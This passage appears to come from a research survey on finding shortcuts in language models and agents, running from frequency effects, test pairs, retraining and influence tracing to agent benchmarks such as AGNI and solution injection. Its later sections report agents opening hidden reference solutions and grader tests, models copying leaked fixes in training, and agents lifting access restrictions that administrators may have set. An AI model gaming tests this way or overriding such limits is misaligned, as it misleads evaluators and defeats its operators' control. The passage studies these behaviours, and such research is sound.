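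These results are hard to explain if the model uses a general procedure for multiplication, but they don't show that frequency caused the errors. The main confounder is difficulty. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply by. Small numbers are common too, and their products have few digits. The cipher experiments in "Embers of Autoregression" largely avoided this problem by comparing shifts of equal difficulty.

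Later work suggests that frequency matters more for some tasks than for others. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the output probabilities of the Pythia models, also trained on the Pile, with counts of related phrases there. Larger models' outputs followed the counts more closely only on factual questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel text. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for linking models' knowledge to their training text, also found that models answer questions about an entity more accurately when the entity and the answer often occur together in that text.

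For facts, however, a correlation between accuracy and frequency in the training data is not a sign of a shortcut. A model has to learn from its training data that Paris is the capital of France, and seeing it more often should help. The same correlation is more suspicious in multiplication, where the right answer doesn't depend on how often the numbers appear.

### Changing the cue and leaving the task alone

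Test pairs control for difficulty more directly. A researcher writes two versions of a question that differ only in the suspected cue, so that the cue favours the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other. If accuracy differs between the versions, the model's answers depend on the cue or on something that changed with it. HANS applied this idea to word overlap.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, on 21,606 examples linking pairs of entities, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each kind of link had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately bland. A place might be "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its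 country, while a work and its genre shared "an established relationship" in a sentence with a different structure.

Because the sentences meant nearly the same thing, a model that went by meaning should complete a place with its country in either of them. The researchers tested this by putting entities into a pattern from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same grammatical type, and paraphrased the sentences in a new pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct completions:

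| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model had clearly come to rely on a match between pattern and subject. As long as the pattern matched, reversing the meaning with antonyms made almost no difference. But the pattern was not enough by itself, because random words in the same pattern reduced accuracy to 13 per cent. Shaib and colleagues' criteria for a pure pattern shortcut also require high scores with random words, so the results only partly fit their account.

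Shaib and colleagues then tested models that they had not fine-tuned, using prompts from Flan, a public collection of instructions. On questions about the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69 per cent for "in-domain" prompts and 36 per cent for "cross-domain" ones. OLMo-2-7B went from 85 to 48 per cent. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not know which patterns had appeared with which subject in each model's training data. They counted a prompt as in-domain if the model answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain otherwise. A prompt that a model gets wrong for any reason therefore counts as cross-domain, and the model will probably get the versions with synonyms wrong too. Sceptics make the same complaint about environments that researchers define by success. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and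 Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on Flan.

Test pairs can also mislead when an edit changes more than intended. "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" means the same as "Where is Paris located?", but it is a much rarer way to ask. Even a perfect pair shows only what the finished model relies on. Testing whether the training data are responsible requires changing the data and training a model on the new version.

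### Removing the regularity and training again

In an intervention, researchers train two models on datasets that differ, ideally, only in the suspected regularity, then compare the models on the same test pairs. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times France's area, but OLMo-2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Across countries, the logarithms of area and number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62. Picking the country mentioned more often is therefore a reasonable heuristic, but it gives the wrong answer for pairs like France and Brazil.

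The researchers trained small networks with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus varying numbers of sentences stating which of two countries was larger. At regular points in training, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the network's choices from three inputs: which country had appeared more often in training so far, which came first in the question, and which was really larger. They measured each input's importance by how much the statistical model's accuracy fell without it.

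When comparison sentences made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, the networks went through three phases. They first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, a tendency that peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Then they favoured a position, always naming the first country or always the last. From about step 2,500, their answers increasingly followed the true areas. With 1 per cent of such sentences, the networks skipped the position phase, and with 0.01 per cent or none, they stayed in it. Changing the proportion of comparison sentences did not affect the early preference for frequently mentioned countries.

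The frequency preference changed when Chan and colleagues altered how often countries appeared. They sampled the ordinary text so that it mentioned every country about equally often, and separately did the same for the comparison sentences. Balancing only the ordinary text made the frequency phase much weaker, and balancing both made it almost disappear. With both balanced, the networks learned the true comparison earliest. The pattern was the same for national income. Each version of the experiment used three random seeds.

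This is good evidence that the frequency shortcut depends on uneven mentions. It is less clear why the networks also learned the task faster, because equal sampling both removes a misleading cue and gives a network more practice with countries that would otherwise rarely appear in its training data. The position habit shows that a bias need not fit anything in the environment. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so always choosing the first country gives exactly 50 per cent accuracy.

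Chan and colleagues found the same phases in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained only on natural text, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. This evidence is again observational, because nobody retrained these larger models on text with equal mentions.

Full retraining is too expensive for most models. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper procedure for models whose developers have published both the data and saved copies from different points in training. A researcher loads a saved copy, edits the documents that came next in training, repeats only that stretch, and compares the result with the original model at the same point. For example, to test whether a model learned that Paris is the capital of France from texts that mention both, the researcher edits those texts so that the two no longer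 appear together. Nadkarni and colleagues also swapped the gender of pronouns in texts about particular professions to study gender bias. The edited documents did not fully account for the model's behaviour in either case.

The effect is usually incomplete like this, which makes it difficult to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts or grammatical rules. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"), removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy from 86 to 54 per cent, close to chance. For facts that the training text supported, accuracy fell by less than four points from about 20 per cent. Deleting sentences even helped with some facts. For example, removing the text about Warsaw meant that it was no longer a competing answer to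 Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

A small effect may mean that the suspected regularity did not matter, that the filter missed some examples, or that the model found other evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues recount an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still accepted them, apparently because related phrases remained.

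A large effect can mislead too, because removing facts also removes text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this. The researchers deleted information from Persian training text to see whether models could supply it from English. They also made a comparison version by removing a similar amount of text at random while keeping every sentence that named the entities in question. If a model lacks a fact only when trained on the first version, the smaller amount of text does not explain the loss.

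Linguists call such experiments "controlled rearing". According to *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026), most of them test what lets a model extend a pattern to new cases, and few test what stops it. The second question is at least as important for shortcuts, since a developer wants to know which examples would have kept a rule from spreading too far. Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another, as it seems to have done with BERT, so anyone who removes a shortcut this way needs new test pairs for its replacement.

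### Tracing answers to documents

Retraining tests one suspicion at a time, and somebody has to have the suspicion first. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, work in the other direction. They start from an answer and estimate how much each training document contributed to it. Up to a choice of sign, the formula is

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d.

Here d is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's parameters, and g is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The document scores high if the two largely agree. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it corrects for the same push moving some parameters further than others. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

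*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this to two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It scored five million training documents for their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample.

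Documents that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to the others, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure rather than retrieving answers. That is plausible, but questions about slopes also share vocabulary and layout, and influence scores are sensitive to such surface features. The sample of training data contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models were trained on.

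Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to test how far such scores can be trusted. They selected answers that a model got right only when its training text included the relevant sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. With the best of three approximations, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind for phrases such as "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent.

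Many of the remaining sentences were more loosely related to the answer. One about a boy who hurt his knee, for instance, may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, most of the top sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France. So influence functions found relevant text, but a researcher who inferred the cause from the top ten documents would often have been wrong. The models were small, and the group trained each with a single random seed.

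Other checks have had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Deleting the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often, and influence-based rankings worked better than simpler ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the documents. Planted facts are probably an easy case, because a few examples contain all the evidence. A shortcut such as preferring longer answers may come from thousands of documents that each contribute too little to rank high.

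Tracing is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses that retraining can test, though retraining requires some of the computation that tracing was meant to avoid. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its influence scores by retraining.

### Inspecting what the model learned

The methods so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside language models to see how they solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity from a different problem, and recorded how much the answer changed. They repeated this for many components to find the part of the network that does the arithmetic. In Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, this part needed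 only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons there.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range somewhat more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. None of them computes 158, but many of them make it slightly more probable, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it resembles tallying more than take-the-best.

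The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. Slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of applicable rules. But together the rules gave the correct answer less support on the sums it got wrong.

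GPT-J was one of the four models in this study, and a bag of partial rules could explain why its accuracy varied so much from number to number in Razeghi and colleagues' tests. To show that frequent numbers have better rules, someone would have to relate the strength of each rule to how often the numbers appear in the Pile, or retrain the model on text with different numbers in it.

Inspection misleads mainly because people find the patterns they know how to look for. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped sufficiently with a category. They also note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, so models that process numbers digit by digit might calculate differently. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) provides some contrary evidence.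 A suitable decoder recovered the value of a number almost perfectly from the internal representations of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. However, a model can represent its inputs exactly and still combine them by rough rules. The contrast between Nikankin and colleagues' findings and those of Ruis and colleagues may also be smaller than it seems. The models in the Ruis study wrote out the steps of a calculation, and a model could follow a general procedure in those steps while using partial rules for each small sum.

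Inspection does not have to involve neurons. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned the laws behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits, from their geometry. Newton's law gives the force as well:

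F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

The researchers trained the network further to output this force, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The test was able to detect Newton's law, because it found the law every time with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The network seems to have learned ways of continuing an orbit that worked very well for the training task but were of little use for calculating force.

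Results with the board game Othello point to what such a network may learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model of the game to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. In Dalla Riva's terms, the model had merged states that training gave it little reason to separate at that moment. (The match with the theory is loose, because two such boards will usually allow different moves later in the game.)

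The orbit data contained positions but no forces, which explains at most part of the shortcut. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisited the same problem and found that how many past positions a transformer can use determines what it learns. With a long context it fitted the geometry of the orbit, as Kepler did, and with a short one it learned a model based on forces. If the same kind of data can lead to either rule, the shortcut depends on both the data and the design of the learner, and changing either might remove it.

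### A worked example

Suppose we suspect that a model prefers the longer answer when a question has two options. The invented figures below show how much we could conclude from each step.

| Accuracy | Longer answer is right | Shorter answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 55% |
| After retraining with length and correctness uncorrelated | 88% | 84% |

If the questions are paired so that only the lengths differ, the 40-point gap in the first row shows that length affects the original model's answers. The model doesn't rely on length alone, because a model that did would score 100 and 0.

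To estimate how often length decides, assume that the model follows it on a share s of the questions and otherwise answers on the merits with accuracy a. Then

- longer answer right: s + (1 − s)a = 0.95
- shorter answer right: (1 − s)a = 0.55.

Subtracting gives s = 0.40, and a is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. For the retrained model, s is 0.04 and a is about 0.88. These estimates depend on the assumption, because a model in which length has a small effect on every answer could produce the same table.

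The retraining provides evidence that the shortcut depends on the training data. If nothing else changed between the two training sets, the correlation between length and correctness was responsible for 36 of the 40 points. A careful researcher would also retrain on a set with the same number of edited questions but the correlation intact, to check whether the editing itself made the difference.

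The remaining four-point difference could be chance if each column has 200 questions, because its standard error is then about 3.5 points. With 1,000 questions per column, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the model probably still has some preference for length. That preference might come from pre-training, or from another feature that goes with length, such as careful qualifications. The table also doesn't show how the model now reaches its answers. It may have learned to judge content better, or it may have found a second cue that these pairs hold constant, and another random seed might have led to a different cue.

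Whether the retrained model is better depends on where people use it. If the longer answer is right in a share v of cases, the accuracies in per cent are

- original model: 55 + 40v
- retrained model: 84 + 4v.

The two models are equally accurate when v = 29/36, or about 0.81. If length has a validity of 0.8 in the training environment, both score about 87 per cent there, and a developer who tested only on similar questions would see no benefit from the retraining. Where length is uninformative, the original model drops to 75 per cent and the retrained one scores 86. Where the longer answer is right 95 times in 100, the original model is ahead by five points, so removing the shortcut was a mistake.

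### What outsiders can do

Most of the evidence above comes from models whose training data is public, which is not true of the leading commercial models. The methods an outsider can use depend on how much a developer has released.

| Method | Only the answers | Parameters, but no data | Parameters and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency correlations | With substitute text | With substitute text or estimated counts | Yes |
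| Test pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining without the regularity | No | Further training only | Yes, at a cost |
| Tracing to documents | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection of the network | No | Yes | Yes |

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues and one answer. The researchers counted how often the answers appeared in a million sentences of Dutch news, which served as substitute text. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with average accuracy, and the result was similar for proprietary models and those with public parameters. However, common words are probably easier answers for people too, so difficulty is again a confounder. It is also uncertain whether Dutch news resembles the models' training data.

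If a model's parameters are public, a researcher may be able to estimate the missing counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to estimate how often a term appeared in training from how well a linear function approximates the way the model encodes facts about it. The researchers fitted their method to OLMo, where the counts are known, and then predicted counts for GPT-J without using its training data, with about the same accuracy.

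Further training on balanced examples can show that a shortcut can be removed, but not that the original data caused it, because the new examples might also override a bias that came from elsewhere. For a model that only returns answers, test pairs are still the best tool. They can show that the model relies on length, but any explanation of why it does so is a conjecture.

Even correcting for a shortcut is harder without the training data. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study a way to do this without changing the model. A second model rewrites each question so that the cue takes different values, for instance by making the answers longer or shorter, and the user takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions. They prove that the best weights depend on the training distribution, and that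 in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test questions. In practice, they run tests to choose among several ways of weighting. This approach came close to the accuracy of models fine-tuned on balanced data, so an outsider can sometimes suppress a shortcut without finding out where it came from.

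## Tests that break one assumption behind an agent's strategy

Paired questions work well for a model that answers in one step, but an agent may issue dozens of commands to finish a task. Each command can rely on something the user never mentioned, such as a folder being writable or a program behaving as usual. These assumptions mostly hold, so a strategy that never checks them is fast and usually right. To see what an agent does when one is false, researchers have to identify its assumptions, change the environment so that one fails, and leave the rest of the task unchanged.

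In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that does this automatically. Its tasks take place in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, and range from simple file processing to machine learning.

### From a successful run to a false assumption

A terminal task consists of an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. AGNI first has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt the task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 reads the attempts, lists the assumptions behind them and proposes changes that would make one of those assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the computer responds to its commands. The instruction and the standard of success stay the same.

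One task is to count the lines in some log files that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. A simple text search works if the files use the common UTF-8 encoding. AGNI saved the same records as UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so the search finds nothing and reports no error. In one run, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 noted that the zero counts looked suspicious, but repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

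Each task then has three versions:

| Version | Instruction | Environment | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As written | Original | Same |
| Changed | As written | Changed | Same |
| Disclosed | With a note describing the change | Changed | Same |

The note takes two to six sentences to describe what is unusual about the environment, and gives no hint about how to deal with it. Singh and colleagues compare the versions by pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, which they estimate from five attempts at each task:

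- adaptation gap = pass@1 on the original tasks − pass@1 on the changed tasks
- disclosure gain = pass@1 on the disclosed tasks − pass@1 on the changed tasks
- recovery = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones and 81 per cent of the disclosed ones. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and disclosure recovers 70 per cent of the gap.

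### What the checks select for

A failure on a changed task would mean little if nobody could solve the task, or if the change had nothing to do with the agent's strategy. AGNI therefore keeps a change only if

- a solution adapted to the new environment passes the grader
- the original reference solution fails
- GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts
- the successful attempts differ from the earlier ones in the expected way, and each contains evidence that the agent dealt with the change
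- no attempt cheats, for instance by faking the files that the grader inspects.

These checks make AGNI good at isolating a failed strategy, but they also mean that the adaptation gap does not estimate how often agents fail in use. AGNI drops every change after which the old solution still works, and that probably includes most changes on real computers. It also instructs GPT-5.5 to produce changes that lower the score of a weaker or less careful agent. Nobody has measured how many tasks in deployment involve a change of this kind, but if 2 per cent did, an adaptation gap of 30 points would reduce overall success by only 0.6 points.

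Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the changes could plausibly happen, even though it had also generated them. It rated 72 per cent of the 345 changes in the final test sets at 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility.

Other models rarely solved the tasks in ways that avoided the changes, even though the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs. Depending on the model and task set, between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of runs on changed tasks touched the altered part of the environment, and at most 2.7 per cent of successful runs avoided it.

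### How far the scores fell

The researchers tested seven models with the same harness on tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs of original and changed tasks), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). The table shows pass@1 in per cent, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
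| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

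Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The average drop was 30.7 points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, but these figures are hard to compare because a model that solves 21 per cent of the original tasks cannot drop more than 21 points. As a proportion of the original score, the average drops were about 37, 41 and 29 per cent respectively.

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but about 12 points lower than both on the changed ones. It also fell behind them on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-OSS-120B led Grok-4.20 on the original Endless Terminals tasks and trailed it on the changed ones, but this reversal did not occur in the other two sets. With so few pairs, differences of a few points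 may be due to chance.

GPT-5.5's position is harder to judge. AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve in both versions, which favours the model, but it also targeted assumptions that GPT-5.5 had made, which puts the model at a disadvantage.

More reasoning helped some models considerably. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent, but its gap shrank by only four points because its score on the original tasks rose too. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without reasoning and still had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals, 15.1 points. More reasoning between commands can therefore help an agent adapt,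 as the view that shortcuts are removable faults predicts, but a model can adapt comparatively well without it.

### Noticing a change and finding its cause

On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. One possible explanation is that agents fail mainly because they don't notice that anything has changed. To test this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent "recognised" a change if it treated some result as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified what had changed, and "revised" its strategy if it found a way past the obstacle.

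| Share of runs reaching each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed changes equally often. Grok-4.20 did worse mainly because, after noticing that something was wrong, it less often worked out what it was. This fits the results on disclosure, because the note names the altered component, which the agent would otherwise have to find in a whole operating system.

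Agents that haven't diagnosed a failure often repeat the approach that failed. Grok-4.20 did this in 40.7 per cent of runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 45 per cent of the time it followed one repetition immediately with another. One task required the agent to start a server in the background, but AGNI had blocked `nohup`, the command agents normally used for this. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, stopped using `nohup` and started the server directly. In another, it kept using `nohup` and never got the server to work.

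The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 warrants caution, partly because one of the two models also served as the judge. A change of strategy counted as "revised" only if it cleared the obstacle, so a low rate of revision partly reflects a low rate of success. This affects the diagnosis figures less, but the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with none, so some of the difference may come from the setting rather than the model. An agent that writes less between commands also gives the judge less evidence of a diagnosis.

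### Leaving the answer in the workspace

While AGNI removes something that an agent's strategy needs, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual strategy unnecessary by placing a complete answer to the task in the agent's environment, a method called solution injection. An agent that keeps to its usual strategy should succeed about as often as before, while one that takes account of what it finds could do much better.

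For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, the answer was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps for email, music and payments, the researchers added a command whose description said it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a discovery when the file or command appeared in the text the agent received, and an interaction when the agent then issued any command that referred to it. The table gives the ranges for GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained on terminal tasks.

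| Task set | Runs with a discovery | Runs with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The answers were therefore easy to find, but agents mostly did not use them. GPT-OSS-120B's success on Terminal-Bench rose from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent, but on the other two sets it rose by less than three percentage points. A more obvious file name did not increase use of the file. On SWE-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4 per cent of runs and one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0 per cent.

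Engländer and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of "environmental curiosity", the tendency to investigate relevant things one did not expect to find. On Terminal-Bench, however, their standard prompt required the agent to investigate every file it discovered. GPT-OSS-120B's interaction rate was 37.1 per cent with this prompt and 23.1 per cent with a plainer one. The higher rate therefore partly measures obedience, and by that standard it is a poor result, because the agent ignored an explicit instruction in most runs.

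To test whether the agents had seen the answer and chosen not to use it, the researchers used GLM-4.7 to judge what each agent wrote in the three turns after every discovery that led to no interaction. It found no run in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in only 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of these runs, depending on the model and the task set. On SWE-Bench, agents never mentioned the answer in over 96 per cent of these runs. Results were more mixed on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the file in half of the runs and, in another 45 per cent, mentioned it but carried on without a plan to open it.

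The researchers checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found the quoted evidence correct in all of them. This rules out frequent open refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the file had no effect on the agent, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its actions.

A further experiment showed that the agents could use the answers. When GPT-OSS-120B first came across the file, the researchers asked it whether anything it had seen might be relevant to the task, and interaction rose from 37.1 to 53.3 per cent. When they instructed the agent to find and run the file, interaction reached 95.0 per cent and success 81.7 per cent.

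### Tools, reasoning and narrow training

More reasoning helped, as it did with AGNI, but not on every benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B's interaction rate on Terminal-Bench was 11 per cent at low effort, 28 at medium and 37 at high. The rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent on SWE-Bench but stayed close to zero on AppWorld.

Extra tools had the opposite effect. The researchers tested two models in two harnesses, giving agents either a command line alone or a command line and a dedicated file editor. In all four combinations, agents with the editor used a smaller share of the answers they discovered. For GPT-OSS-120B in the SWE-agent harness, the interaction rate fell from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent. Changing the harness alone can therefore alter how an agent responds to its surroundings.

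This result also complicates one of the paper's main claims, that the settings that produce the most curiosity also give the best performance on ordinary tasks. The claim held for prompts, but in the same SWE-agent harness, the editor raised GPT-OSS-120B's success on the unmodified tasks from 5.8 to 50.8 per cent while making it less likely to use the answer. An agent with good tools and a reliable routine has less to gain from exploring, at least in an environment where the routine works.

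To study training, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on either AppWorld tasks or a broader range of terminal tasks, and then tested both versions on AppWorld with the answer available:

| Result on AppWorld | Trained on AppWorld | Trained on varied terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 44.2% | 34.5% |
| Interaction in one attempt | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Interaction at least once in ten attempts | 26.9% | 41.5% |

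The narrowly trained agent was less likely to depart from its routine. On the unmodified tasks, it led by nine points in a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained agent was slightly more likely to succeed at least once (64 against 62 per cent). Training on the same kind of task did not always make an agent less likely to use the answer. On SWE-Bench, an agent trained on software repairs used it in 21.5 per cent of runs, compared with 14.8 per cent for the agent trained on terminal tasks. Narrow training may make agents less attentive to the unexpected in some environments, but these results don't establish a general rule.

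### Whether an agent should use a leaked answer

Other researchers count the same behaviour as cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder that agents could reach, and recorded every time an agent opened them. A note in the folder explained that the files were there to validate the tasks. With no further instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 per cent of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 per cent. Engländer and colleagues measured similar rates, 37 to 50 per cent, on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, but considered them too low.

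*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced the method, gives the reason for the opposite verdict, which is that the agent retrieves an answer it should have computed. Developers also try to keep such answers out of training. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models training on software tasks were copying fixes from a project's stored history, and removed the leaked material. An agent trained in environments cleaned this way has had little opportunity to learn that a ready-made answer might be worth using, so ignoring one would be a habit that fits its training environment.

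Which verdict is right depends on the user. A programmer whose folder already contains a working repair would usually want the agent to find it, while an examiner would not. The agents in the first study could not tell which of the two they were working for, and a file called `solution.sh` could belong to either. Explicit instructions resolve this ambiguity for some models. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files when told to stay away from solutions and tests. A vaguer warning against unintended ways of solving the task only reduced its rate of opening them to 15.9 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 59.8 per cent under the same warning.

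In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them. The programmer would be satisfied with this and the examiner would have a fair chance to object, but neither study's main measure distinguishes using the tests openly from copying them silently.

A milder form of the problem affects AGNI. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a folder has become read-only, and an agent could adapt by restoring its own write access. In another task, the agent has to delete a setting that stops the computer from searching for software packages. An administrator might have introduced either restriction on purpose, and the better agent would then stop and ask. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while violating operational constraints, and suggest testing for this separately. Until someone does, we can't assume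 that a smaller adaptation gap is an improvement.

### Changes chosen beforehand

In most tests of this kind, researchers list the changes they will make before watching any agent. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about fine-tuning a model on records of successful runs, usually those of a stronger model. The researchers replaced the names of the agent's actions in 16 simulated environments, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. They kept the descriptions of what each action does, so an agent that read them had all the information it needed.

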